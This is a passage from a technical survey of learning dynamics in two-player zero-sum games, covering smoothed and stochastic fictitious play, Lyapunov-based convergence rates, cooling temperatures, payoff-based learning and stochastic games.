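where ω is the fastest rotation at the rest point. This is a quarter of the exact local limit. In return, the distance to the Nash distribution shrinks at least as fast as e^(−η/2) per update, apart from a constant factor. For the worked example at τ = 0.1, the largest step they allow is 0.0034, with a guaranteed halving about every 400 updates.

Since ω is proportional to 1/τ, the step must shrink like τ², and the number of updates must grow like 1/τ². The duality gap at the Nash distribution is proportional to τ. A player with T updates can therefore choose τ proportional to T^(−1/2) and reach a gap of the same order, apart from logarithmic factors. This is the rate that So and Ma state. Their guarantee is only local, and their proof requires a starting point closer to the Nash distribution at lower temperatures.

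For zero-sum games, Faizal and colleagues obtain nearly the same rate from any starting point. They use the function S = G₁ + G₂, whose curvature is at most k²/τ if payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and k is the larger number of actions. One update changes S by its slope in the direction of the step plus a curvature term, so

S_new ≤ (1 − η)S + 2k²η²/τ + 2ητ log k.

After T updates with the same η, the duality gap is at most

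(1 − η)ᵀS(0) + 2k²η/τ + 2τ log k.

The three terms come from the starting point, the overshoot and the smoothing. Lowering τ reduces the smoothing term but increases the overshoot term, so η must fall faster than τ. Making each term equal to ε/3 requires τ = ε/(6 log k) and η = ε²/(36k² log k), and the number of updates is then (1/η) log(3S(0)/ε). With two actions per player and ε = 0.1, at most about 41,000 updates are needed.

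These are worst-case numbers. If we halve the payoffs in the worked example to fit the range, the required temperature is 0.024 and the step is 0.0001, about a thirtieth of the local stability limit. The bound applies only to the duality gap, not to the distance to the Nash distribution.

### Why contraction arguments need a high temperature

The simpler alternative to the Lyapunov proof requires the map from (x, y) to (p(y), q(x)) to be a contraction, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a fixed factor. *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* (Wang, 2026) gives the best general condition of this kind for logit choice.

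The proof has to bound how strongly logit choice responds to payoffs. If the payoffs change by a small vector z, the probabilities change by Σz/τ, where

Σ = diag(p) − ppᵀ

and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. This is a covariance matrix: z·Σz is the variance of the entries of z when actions are drawn from p. If z has length 1, two of its entries can differ by at most √2. The variance of numbers in an interval is at most a quarter of its squared length, so here it is at most ½. Older arguments used 1 in place of ½, which doubled the temperature they needed.

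Wang also counts only the part of the payoff matrix that affects behaviour. Let a be the largest factor by which A stretches vectors whose entries add up to zero, after averages have been subtracted from the result. In a two-player zero-sum game, the map is a contraction if

a/(2τ) < 1.

In the worked example, a = 2.5, which gives the same threshold as before, τ > 1.25. The older argument, which uses the full matrix and the constant 1, requires τ > 2.62.

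In continuous time, the distance to the Nash distribution shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1−c)t), where c = a/(2τ) is the contraction factor. At τ = 2.5 this bound is e^(−t/2). At τ = 1.25, c = 1 and the bound no longer guarantees convergence, although the eigenvalues still have real part −1. The Lyapunov bound shrinks at the same rate at both temperatures.

No general argument based only on *a* could do much better. Wang shows this with a population choosing between two actions, where each action has a higher payoff when more people use it. The population has a single rest point down to τ = ½, exactly where the condition for one population stops holding, and three rest points below that temperature. In this common-interest game, a deviation reinforces itself. In a zero-sum game, one player's response counteracts the other's, but *a* measures only the strength of the interaction, not its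 direction. The Lyapunov proof uses the direction to cancel the cross terms.

A second theorem by Wang takes direction into account, but it applies only when the interaction matrix is symmetric. If that matrix also has no positive eigenvalue on the relevant directions, as in the traffic example, there is a unique rest point at every temperature. The theorem does not cover two-player zero-sum games, because their combined interaction matrix is antisymmetric.

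The contraction condition applies to games that are not zero-sum, and it proves convergence even if players move all the way to their targets in every update (η = 1). For such players, the condition is nearly exact in the worked example, where the rest point becomes unstable when ω reaches 1, at τ ≈ 1.22. Players who move only part of the way can converge at much lower temperatures.

### Lowering the temperature during play

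At any fixed temperature, players generally stop short of Nash equilibrium. An obvious remedy is to let τ fall as they play. In continuous time this works at any speed of cooling, as the function S shows. At a fixed temperature, S changes at rate −S + τ[H(p) + H(q)], where H is entropy. A falling temperature can only reduce S further, because G₁ and G₂ are maxima of payoffs that contain τ times a nonnegative entropy. So

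Ṡ ≤ −S + τ(t)(log n + log m).

Multiplying by eᵗ and integrating gives

W(t) ≤ S(t) ≤ e⁻ᵗS(0) + (log n + log m) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−(t−s)) τ(s) ds.

The integral is a weighted average of past temperatures, with most weight on the last few units of time. If τ goes to zero, so does the integral, and the strategies converge to the set of Nash equilibria.

One advantage of slow cooling is that, when there are many equilibria, the players converge to the one with the greatest total entropy. Let L = log n + log m. A change in τ adds at most |τ̇|L to the rate of change of V, so V̇ ≤ −V + |τ̇|L. If |τ̇|/τ goes to zero, then V/τ does too. Since V/τ bounds the divergences from the current Nash distribution, the players follow that distribution as it moves towards the equilibrium with the greatest total entropy. The condition on |τ̇|/τ holds for τ = 1/(1 + t) but not for τ = e⁻ᵗ. With faster cooling, the players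 may reach a different equilibrium.

In discrete time, the inequality of Faizal and colleagues still holds if τ falls between updates, since this only lowers S. Suppose the step in round r is 1/(r + 1) and the temperature is b/√(r + 1), for some constant b. Multiplying the inequality by r + 1 and adding up over the rounds gives

S after r rounds ≤ (4k²/b + 4b log k)/√r.

The best choice is b = k/√(log k), which makes the duality gap at most 8k√(log k)/√r. When each player has two actions, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 18,000 rounds. The players do not have to choose a target accuracy in advance, as they do with the fixed-temperature method. However, the method assumes that each player's record moves towards the smoothed mixed strategy itself, not towards an action drawn from it.

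Leslie and Collins (2004), in *Generalised weakened fictitious play*, prove convergence under much weaker conditions, but without a rate. In their process, players move towards responses that are within εᵣ of the best possible payoff in round r. The process converges to the set of Nash equilibria in every two-player zero-sum game if

- εᵣ goes to zero, at any speed;
- the step sizes go to zero but their sum is infinite;
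- any random errors average out over stretches of play in which the steps add up to a fixed amount.

Logit choice with a falling temperature meets the first condition, because a player loses at most τ times the log of the number of actions. The theorem also covers players who observe only sampled actions, provided the step sizes are fixed in advance and fall faster than 1/log r. In 2000, Ben van der Genugten had already introduced the idea of letting εᵣ shrink to speed up fictitious play in zero-sum games, but the proof covered only particular sequences εᵣ and steps of 1/r.

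The proof by Leslie and Collins treats both the smoothing and the discrete steps as errors that eventually vanish. In the long run, the process follows the unperturbed best-response dynamic, whose paths all converge to the set of Nash equilibria. The same method gives convergence in potential games and in almost all games where one player has two actions.

Players who do not know the payoff matrix need to cool much more slowly. They have to try every action repeatedly to learn its value, and logit choice almost abandons bad actions when τ is small. For this case Leslie and Collins use the temperature

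τ = (range of the player's estimated payoffs)/(ρ log r),

with ρ between 0 and 1. No action's logit probability is then below r^(−ρ) divided by the number of actions. These lower bounds have an infinite sum, which keeps the player experimenting. But if the range of estimates stays the same, the number of rounds must be squared to halve the temperature. A player who reaches a given temperature after 1,000 rounds needs a million rounds to reach half of it.

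### Dynamics without a perturbation

The unperturbed best-response dynamic converges to the set of Nash equilibria without requiring a choice of temperature. Its duality gap is exactly e⁻ᵗW(0), so smoothing does not speed up convergence in continuous time. In the ordinary time of fictitious play, before rescaling, the gap is inversely proportional to time. Ewerhart and Valkanova prove the same rate for zero-sum networks of any size. They note that the rate applies to the sum of all players' gains, so a large network may still take longer to bring each player close to a best response.

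The known guarantees for discrete time are much weaker. Faizal and colleagues cite a 1958 proof that the payoffs in fictitious play converge at least as fast as

r^(−1/(n+m−2)).

For two actions per player, this is r^(−1/2). For ten actions per player, it is r^(−1/18), so halving the guaranteed gap takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the rate is r^(−1/2) for games of any size, but later work disproved this for general tie-breaking rules. The falling-temperature procedure above has an r^(−1/2) guarantee for games of any size, because the smoothing limits how abruptly a target can change between rounds. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (Markakis and Santorinaios, 2026) presents a new unperturbed variant of fictitious play.

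Another possibility is a dynamic that is continuous and still rests exactly at Nash equilibria. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, use the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic for this purpose. Let eᵢ = (Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay be the amount by which action i beats player 1's current average payoff, and let [eᵢ]₊ be eᵢ if it is positive and zero otherwise. Then

ẋᵢ = [eᵢ]₊ − xᵢE₁,

where E₁ is the sum of all [eᵢ]₊, and player 2 follows the same rule. Actions that do better than average gain probability, and every action gives up a proportional share to make room. The dynamic stops only when no action beats the average for either player, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

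The convergence proof resembles the one for V. Let Γ₁ = ½Σᵢ[eᵢ]₊², and define Γ₂ and E₂ in the same way for player 2. Differentiating gives

Γ̇₁ = ẋ·Aẏ − 2E₁Γ₁,  Γ̇₂ = −ẋ·Aẏ − 2E₂Γ₂.

The cross terms cancel in a zero-sum game, and Γ = Γ₁ + Γ₂ falls at rate 2(E₁Γ₁ + E₂Γ₂). Since each Eᵢ is at least √(2Γᵢ), this rate is at least 2Γ^(3/2). Solving the inequality gives Γ ≤ 1/t², and the duality gap is at most 2√Γ, so

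W(t) ≤ 2/t.

This is much slower than exponential decay. With payoffs between −1 and 1, guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 takes 200 units of time, compared with 6.0 for the perturbed dynamic at a suitable temperature. Players in the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic slow down because they move in proportion to what they could gain, which shrinks as they approach equilibrium. In the best-response dynamics, they move at a speed equal to the distance from their targets. The time units are not fully comparable, however, since doubling all payoffs doubles the speed of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic.

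In discrete time, Zhang and Stella use steps proportional to r^(−2/3) and show that Γ falls like r^(−2/3) if players know their payoffs exactly. The duality gap then falls like r^(−1/3), so reducing it by a factor of ten takes up to 1,000 times as many updates, compared with 100 times as many under the r^(−1/2) guarantee.

The advantage of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic is that it has no temperature to tune. Zhang and Stella test this in a rock-paper-scissors game where one of the three wins is worth 12 and the other two are worth 1. In some runs the payoffs change during play, either suddenly or gradually, so that a different win becomes the most valuable. The comparison algorithm perturbs payoffs towards a reference strategy that it updates from time to time. After each change in payoffs, it adapted more slowly than the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, and no single setting of its perturbation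 worked well throughout. With fixed payoffs, the perturbed methods sometimes reached a smaller final gap. Neither of the two perturbed methods tested is a best-response dynamic, so the results do not show how logit choice would have performed.

The final gap is larger partly because Zhang and Stella add noise to the payoffs that players observe. At equilibrium, this noise often makes an action that is as good as the average look better than it is, and the player moves towards it. When the noise makes the action look worse, [eᵢ]₊ is zero, so no opposite movement compensates. The errors therefore do not average out, and Zhang and Stella's theorem guarantees only that Γ eventually falls to a level proportional to the standard deviation of the noise.

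## Do players who learn from actual play converge too?

Unlike the payoff noise in Zhang and Stella's experiments, the noise in stochastic fictitious play does average out. It comes from the players' own random choices. Let xₜ and yₜ be the records after t rounds, and let uₜ₊₁ be the difference between the pure strategy that player 1 draws next and its average, p(yₜ). Player 1's record then becomes

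xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + [p(yₜ) − xₜ + uₜ₊₁]/(t + 1).

Player 2's record follows the same rule with q(xₜ). Without the error u, each round would be a step of the perturbed best-response dynamic with step size 1/(t + 1).

The errors have an average of zero whatever happened in earlier rounds, so errors from different rounds are uncorrelated and their variances add up. For a player with two actions, the variance of each error is at most ¼. The variance of all the noise still to come after round t is therefore at most

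¼[1/(t + 1)² + 1/(t + 2)² + …] < 1/(4t).

After 10,000 rounds, all the noise still to come has a combined standard deviation of at most 0.005, even if the players continue forever. Over any fixed span of rescaled time, the records therefore follow the paths of the differential equation more and more closely. Leslie and Collins give general conditions for this. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the process cannot stall, and their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the noise dies out. Steps of 1/t meet both conditions.

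### Why a convergent equation is not enough

A random process can follow a flow ever more closely without converging to the point that all the flow's paths converge to. In the earlier example of a flow round a circle, every path converges to the only rest point. Near that point, the random process has almost no expected motion, but a random step may carry it past, and the flow then takes it round the circle again. Hofbauer and Sandholm conclude that the process visits every part of the circle infinitely often.

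With steps of 1/t, this conclusion depends on how the flow slows down near the rest point. Suppose its speed there is k times the distance to the point. After s units of rescaled time, the distance of an approaching path has shrunk like e^(−ks), while the remaining noise has shrunk like e^(−s/2). If k is above ½, the noise eventually exceeds the distance and the process always starts another lap, but if k is below ½, the process eventually fails to get past the point and converges to it.

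Chain recurrent states, a concept from Charles Conley's work in the 1970s, are those that can recur when small shocks occasionally disturb a flow. An ε-chain is a sequence of path segments, each lasting at least one unit of time, with a jump shorter than ε from the end of each segment to the start of the next. A state is chain recurrent if, for every ε > 0, some ε-chain leads from the state back to itself. Every state on the circle is chain recurrent, because a tiny jump past the rest point lets a path complete a lap. Benaïm and Hirsch proved that stochastic fictitious play converges, with probability one, to a connected set of chain recurrent states.

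In a zero-sum game, the Lyapunov function V leaves only one such state. Suppose V equals c > 0 at the start of a chain. Since V̇ ≤ −V, the first piece of path reduces V to at most c/e, or about 0.37c. A jump shorter than ε can raise V by at most some amount ω, which goes to zero with ε because V is continuous. Every later piece again reduces V by a factor of at least e before the next jump adds at most ω. After the first piece, V therefore never exceeds 0.37c + 1.6ω. For small enough ε this is less than c, so the chain cannot return to its start. The only chain recurrent state is the one with V = 0, the Nash distribution. (The argument also works if V is infinite on the boundary of the simplex, which every path has left by the end of the first piece.)

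A Lyapunov function does not always rule out other chain recurrent states. If a game has a connected set of rest points and the function takes different values on it, a chain can climb along the set in tiny jumps, because the flow leaves those points fixed. Hofbauer and Sandholm rule this out in potential games by assuming that the perturbation functions are very smooth, or that no rest point has an eigenvalue with zero real part. Zero-sum games need no extra assumption because they have only one rest point.

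### The convergence theorem

In any two-player zero-sum game, the records in stochastic fictitious play converge to the Nash distribution with probability one, whatever the players' first actions (Hofbauer and Sandholm, Theorem 6.1(ii)). This result requires that the payoff shocks be independent across rounds and players, and that their distribution meet the conditions under which shocks are equivalent to a perturbation function v.

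Because p and q are continuous, the choice probabilities converge to the same limit as the records. In the worked example [[2, −1], [−1, 1]] with logit choice and τ = 0.1, the share of rounds in which player 1 has used the first row and the probability that player 1 uses it in the next round both approach 0.409.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence. Baudin and Laraki (2022), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, describe the rate as an open problem even when players repeat a single game. For logit choice in zero-sum games, however, the function S = G₁ + G₂ gives a simple bound on the average duality gap. The earlier inequality for the change in S per update assumed that players move towards their exact targets, but it also holds on average if they move towards randomly drawn actions. The draws equal the targets on average, so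 they leave the first-order change in S the same, and the curvature term already allows for the largest possible step. With η = 1/(t + 1), multiplying by t + 1 and adding up over the rounds gives

average duality gap after t rounds ≤ 2τ log k + 2k²(1 + log t)/(τt).

where k is again the larger number of actions and payoffs lie between −1 and 1. With two actions per player and τ = 0.1, the smoothing term is 0.139, and after 10,000 rounds the other term is 0.082. The guarantee of 8k√(log k)/√t for a suitably falling temperature also carries over, as an average.

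The linear approximation gives a more precise result for records close to the Nash distribution. Under logit choice at a common temperature, the errors in the two records eventually have the same variances as if both players had drawn every action independently from the Nash distribution. The errors in one record are also eventually uncorrelated with those in the other, because the effects of the players' reactions to each other's errors, through A and −A, cancel. In the worked example at τ = 0.1, the standard deviation of player 1's record is about 0.49/√t, or 0.005 after 10,000 rounds. The same formula holds at lower temperatures, but only after more rounds, because t must be well above ω², where ω is the rotation speed. The value of ω² is about 144 at τ = 0.1 and 14,400 at τ = 0.01.

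### Players who see only their own payoffs

In stochastic fictitious play, players have to know their payoff matrix and observe the opponent's actions, but only because they use this information to calculate the expected payoff of each action. Leslie and Collins let players estimate those payoffs from experience. Their players need not know the rules, see the opponent or even realise that they are in a game. Each player keeps a mixed strategy and one payoff estimate per action. In every round n, the player

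1. draws an action from the current mixed strategy and receives a payoff;
2. moves the estimate for that action a fraction μₙ of the way towards the payoff, leaving the other estimates unchanged;
3. moves the mixed strategy a fraction λₙ of the way towards the perturbed best response to the estimates.

The opponent is learning too, so old payoffs are out of date. Leslie and Collins deal with this by making strategies change much more slowly than estimates, so that the ratio of their step sizes, λₙ/μₙ, goes to zero. For example, μₙ = n^(−0.6) and λₙ = 1/n meet all the conditions. The strategy's step is then 6% of the estimate's step after 1,000 rounds, and 0.4% after a million.

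If the strategies x and y stood still, player 1's estimate Qᵢ for action i would on average follow

Q̇ᵢ = xᵢ((Ay)ᵢ − Qᵢ),

where the factor xᵢ appears because the estimate changes only when the player uses the action. As long as xᵢ is positive, Qᵢ converges to the true expected payoff (Ay)ᵢ. A theorem on two-speed processes that Vivek Borkar proved in 1997 then implies that the estimates keep up with the slowly moving strategies. Leslie and Collins's Theorem 7 states that the estimation errors go to zero with probability one and that the strategies follow the perturbed best-response dynamic in the long run. By Theorem 8, the strategies converge to the Nash distribution with probability one in two-player zero-sum games. They also converge to a Nash distribution in games where any number of players all receive the same payoff.

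The players may also adjust their strategies at very different speeds. If player 2 is much faster, player 2's strategy is always close to q(x), and player 1's follows

ẋ = p(q(x)) − x.

Leslie and Collins find a Lyapunov function for this equation in zero-sum games. With the sign reversed, it is G₂(x) − τv(x), which is the part of V that depends on x. It changes at the rate

−(Aq(x) + τ∇v(x))·(p(q(x)) − x),

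which is negative away from the rest point, because moving towards the perturbed best response raises player 1's perturbed payoff against q(x).

Different speeds even produce convergence in some games where equal speeds lead to cycles. In Jordan's three-player matching pennies, the slowest player's probability of heads follows an equation with one variable. If this player shows heads more than half the time, the others' responses make tails the better choice, so the probability falls back to one half. Leslie and Collins also prove convergence for logit players in Shapley's version of rock-paper-scissors. The players do not have to agree on who is slower, because if each independently draws an exponent ρ from a continuous distribution between 0.5 and 1 and uses λₙ = n^(−ρ), their speeds differ with probability one. Payoff estimates must still change faster than strategies.

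In 2005, Leslie and Collins published a simpler method, individual Q-learning, which needs no separate mixed strategy. Players draw each action from the perturbed best response to their current estimates. After using an action that had probability pᵢ, a player moves that action's estimate by the fraction μₙ/pᵢ instead of μₙ. An action with a probability of 1% is thus corrected 1% as often but by 100 times as much. As Faizal and colleagues explain, this makes the average change in each estimate proportional to the gap between the true expected payoff and the estimate, without the factor xᵢ.

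Let q be player 2's current strategy. On average, player 1's estimates then follow

Q̇ = Aq − Q.

If y is a weighted average of player 2's past strategies, with ẏ = q − y, then the difference Q − Ay shrinks like e⁻ᵗ, so player 1 eventually behaves as if responding to y. The same applies to player 2 and a weighted average x of player 1's past strategies. The two averages therefore follow the perturbed best-response dynamic in the long run, although neither player calculates them. In two-player zero-sum games, individual Q-learning converges to the Nash distribution with probability one.

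### How many rounds payoff-based learning needs

These theorems describe what happens after infinitely many rounds. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) bound the error after a finite number. Their algorithm for matrix games resembles the two-speed method of Leslie and Collins, but the strategy's step is a constant fraction of the estimate's step. The proof combines V with the squared errors of the payoff estimates. Estimation errors can increase V, and strategy changes can make the estimates worse, so the constant must be small enough for the total to fall.

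With steps proportional to 1/n, the average duality gap is at most

ε + 2τ log k

after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. The second term is the smoothing error of the Nash distribution. The bound therefore measures how quickly players approach the accuracy that a given temperature allows, not how quickly they approach a Nash equilibrium.

To make the whole gap small, the players must also lower τ, and the number of rounds then grows exponentially because logit choice rarely tries bad actions. The theorem requires the ratio of the two step sizes to be at most a constant times ℓ³τ³/k², where ℓ is a lower bound on the choice probabilities. With two actions, τ = 0.1 and the earlier lower bound for logit choice, this limit is about 10⁻³⁰ times the constant. The result is formally of order 1/ε, but the algorithm would be too slow to use with a ratio that small.

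Faizal and colleagues avoid the exponential growth with three changes. They use S in place of V, for its smaller curvature. They divide the estimate's step by the action's probability, as in individual Q-learning. And they start both players from uniform strategies and track how quickly any probability can fall. If the strategy moves by a fraction β in each round, an action's probability falls by at most that fraction. After N rounds, it is therefore at least

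(1 − β)ᴺ/n,

where n is the number of actions. Reducing the effect of the starting point to ε takes roughly log(1/ε)/β rounds, and by then the lower bound is about ε/n. For ε = 0.01 and two actions, this is 0.005, compared with about 2 × 10⁻⁹ from the logit formula at τ = 0.1. The players finish before any action becomes too rare to estimate.

The result is an average duality gap of at most ε, including the smoothing error, after a number of rounds of order

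(1/ε)^(8+ν),

apart from a logarithmic factor. Here ν can be any positive number, but the constants grow as it approaches zero. The bound is also proportional to the tenth power of k. Halving the permitted gap thus multiplies the guaranteed number of rounds by at least 256, compared with about 4 for players who see each other's mixed strategies. This is an upper bound, so actual play may converge much faster. Faizal and colleagues describe it as the first polynomial guarantee for best-response learning from payoffs alone without extra exploration. Chen and colleagues note that another way to avoid very small probabilities is to mix in some uniform play.

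Other algorithms now have better exponents. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) lists guarantees for players who do not see the opponent's actions. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the game, these are t^(−1/8), t^(−1/5) and t^(−1/4) after t rounds, which correspond to (1/ε)⁸, (1/ε)⁵ and (1/ε)⁴ rounds. The guarantees apply to the players' latest strategies and hold with high probability, not just on average.

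Convergence of the latest strategies is a stronger requirement than convergence of their average over time, but it need not be slower when players know the exact payoff of every action. *The Harder Path* (2026) notes that in this case, under a gradient method called optimistic mirror descent, the duality gap of the average strategies shrinks like 1/t, while that of the latest strategies shrinks exponentially. The paper studies the best attainable rate for the latest strategies when players see only their own payoffs and do not communicate.

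### Games that move between states

In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, play moves between finitely many states. The players' actions determine their immediate payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Each player maximises the expected sum of payoffs, with payoffs n rounds ahead multiplied by γⁿ for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A stationary strategy specifies one mixed strategy for each state.

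We can treat each state as a matrix game whose entries are the immediate payoff plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the players knew these values, they could solve each state separately. But they have to learn the values during play, so the matrix games change while the players are learning how to play them.

Sayin and colleagues let each player estimate the value of a state as the payoff from a best response there. The two estimates usually add up to more than zero. In a state where the matrices are exactly zero-sum, the sum of the estimates is the duality gap. If both players mix evenly in the worked example, player 1 expects 0.5 from a best response and player 2 expects 0. With γ = 0.9, the estimated payoffs in a state that always leads to the example's state add up to 0.45 instead of zero.

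Let A and B be the two players' estimated matrices in some state, and let D be the largest absolute entry of A + B. Sayin and colleagues study the unperturbed dynamic, where the sum of the two best-response payoffs,

W = maxᵢ (Ay)ᵢ + maxⱼ (x·B)ⱼ,

now changes at the rate

Ẇ = −W + α·(A + B)β,

with α and β the best responses. The extra term can be as large as D, so W may rise. Sayin and colleagues therefore replace W with

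max{0, W − λD},

where λ is a constant between 1 and 1/γ. The matrices change much more slowly than the strategies, so D is nearly constant on the strategies' timescale. Whenever the new function is positive, W is larger than D and must fall. In the long run, W is therefore at most λD.

Because of this bound, the mismatch between the matrices shrinks to zero. W is also the sum of the two value estimates, and it is never below −D. When the players update their matrices, the immediate payoffs cancel, so the sum of the matrices moves towards γ times the expected W in the next state. That target is at most γλ times the largest D in any state, and γλ is below 1. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.05, for example, the target is at most 94.5% of the current largest mismatch.

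The same argument does not work directly with V. The extra term in V̇ is (p − x)·(A + B)(q − y), which can be as large as 4D, and the resulting simple bounds give a shrinking mismatch only for γ below about 0.2. The extra term in S is p·(A + B)q, which is at most D, although S also has the smoothing term τ[H(p) + H(q)]. Dropping the players' current payoffs from the Lyapunov function therefore helps here, as it did with curvature.

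Once the state games are nearly zero-sum, the players' value estimates track the true values of those games. Shapley showed that repeatedly solving the state games and updating their values converges to the solution of the whole game. Sayin and colleagues use this in Theorem 4.3 to prove that beliefs converge to a stationary Nash equilibrium with probability one, provided play visits every state infinitely often. In their model, the players observe each other's actions and know the payoffs and transition probabilities.

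The guarantees weaken quickly when the assumptions hold only approximately. If the immediate payoffs add up to as much as d instead of zero, the error in the estimated matrices is at most

d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.9 and d = 0.01, this is 2.1. For comparison, immediate payoffs between −1 and 1 give total payoffs between −10 and 10. Sayin and colleagues also analyse players who do not know the payoffs or transition probabilities and choose a random action with a small fixed probability. The resulting beliefs are near an equilibrium, at a distance proportional to that probability. But with γ = 0.9, the bound on what a player could gain by deviating is useful only if the probability of a random action is below about 1 in 8,000.

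### Sharing one value estimate

Baudin and Laraki prevent the mismatch from arising. Their players use perturbed best responses in each state, and both start from the same value estimates, with opposite signs. Each player then moves the estimate towards the perturbed payoff

x·Ay + τv(x) − τv(y)

at the recorded action frequencies x and y, instead of the payoff from a personal best response. Because both players see the same records, they calculate the same number, and the state games remain zero-sum. Sayin and colleagues considered a similar rule for the unperturbed case but rejected it as unnatural, because the players would have to form beliefs about their own strategies.

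The zero-sum theorem of Baudin and Laraki requires that play can reach every state from every other within some fixed number of rounds, whatever the players do. The values update at β times the speed of the strategies, where β is constant. The records then converge with probability one to a set of stationary strategies from which no player can gain more than Cβ in perturbed payoff by deviating, where C depends only on the game. In continuous time, letting β fall to zero removes this error. For discrete play, Baudin and Laraki suggest reducing β each time the players find their duality gap is below a threshold.

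Smoothing also lets these players learn an unknown game. They keep choosing every action, so their averages of past payoffs and transitions converge to the true payoffs and transition probabilities, even if they observe the payoffs with noise. But they must see the opponent's actions and start from common values. In the work of Sayin and colleagues, players don't need common starting values, and they reach an exact equilibrium when they know the game.

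Chen and colleagues do not require the players to have common values or observe each other's actions. Their players keep the value estimates fixed for a block of rounds, learn to play the resulting state games from their own payoffs, and then update the values. The proof uses separate Lyapunov functions for the values, the strategies, the payoff estimates and the mismatch between the two players' values, which is the largest absolute sum of those values in any state. The separate function makes it possible to bound how quickly the mismatch shrinks, which the function of Sayin and colleagues does not do. One part of the error is multiplied by about (1 + γ)/2 in each block, so with γ = 0.9, reducing it tenfold takes about 45 blocks.

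At a fixed temperature, the total number of rounds is of order 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with 1/ε for a single matrix game. Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rate to the mismatch. The smoothing error is also larger because it builds up over future rounds. It is proportional to τ log k/(1 − γ)², and the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 when γ = 0.9. As in matrix games, the bound does not guarantee getting within ε of an exact Nash equilibrium in a polynomial number of rounds.

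*Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) still uses the modified function of Sayin and colleagues to show that the state games become zero-sum in the limit. Given this result, the players' strategies form a fictitious play process with vanishing errors, which tracks the equilibrium of each state game. The paper only sketches this proof and focuses on identical-interest games.

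Without the zero-sum condition, independent learning is much harder in stochastic games than in matrix games. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint play under which no player gains by committing in advance to a different strategy. In a repeated matrix game, players can reach such an equilibrium independently if each has vanishing regret, meaning that in the long run no fixed action would have done better on average. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026) prove in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* that, under a standard assumption about how hard equilibria are to compute, no polynomial-time independent learning method can compute coarse correlated equilibria to high accuracy in stochastic games with general payoffs.

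They also give an algorithm for players who learn the exact expected cost of each of their actions after every episode. Its error after T episodes of H rounds each is of order T^(−3/(3H+1)). Halving the error takes about 2.5 times as many episodes when H = 1 and about 1,300 times as many when H = 10.
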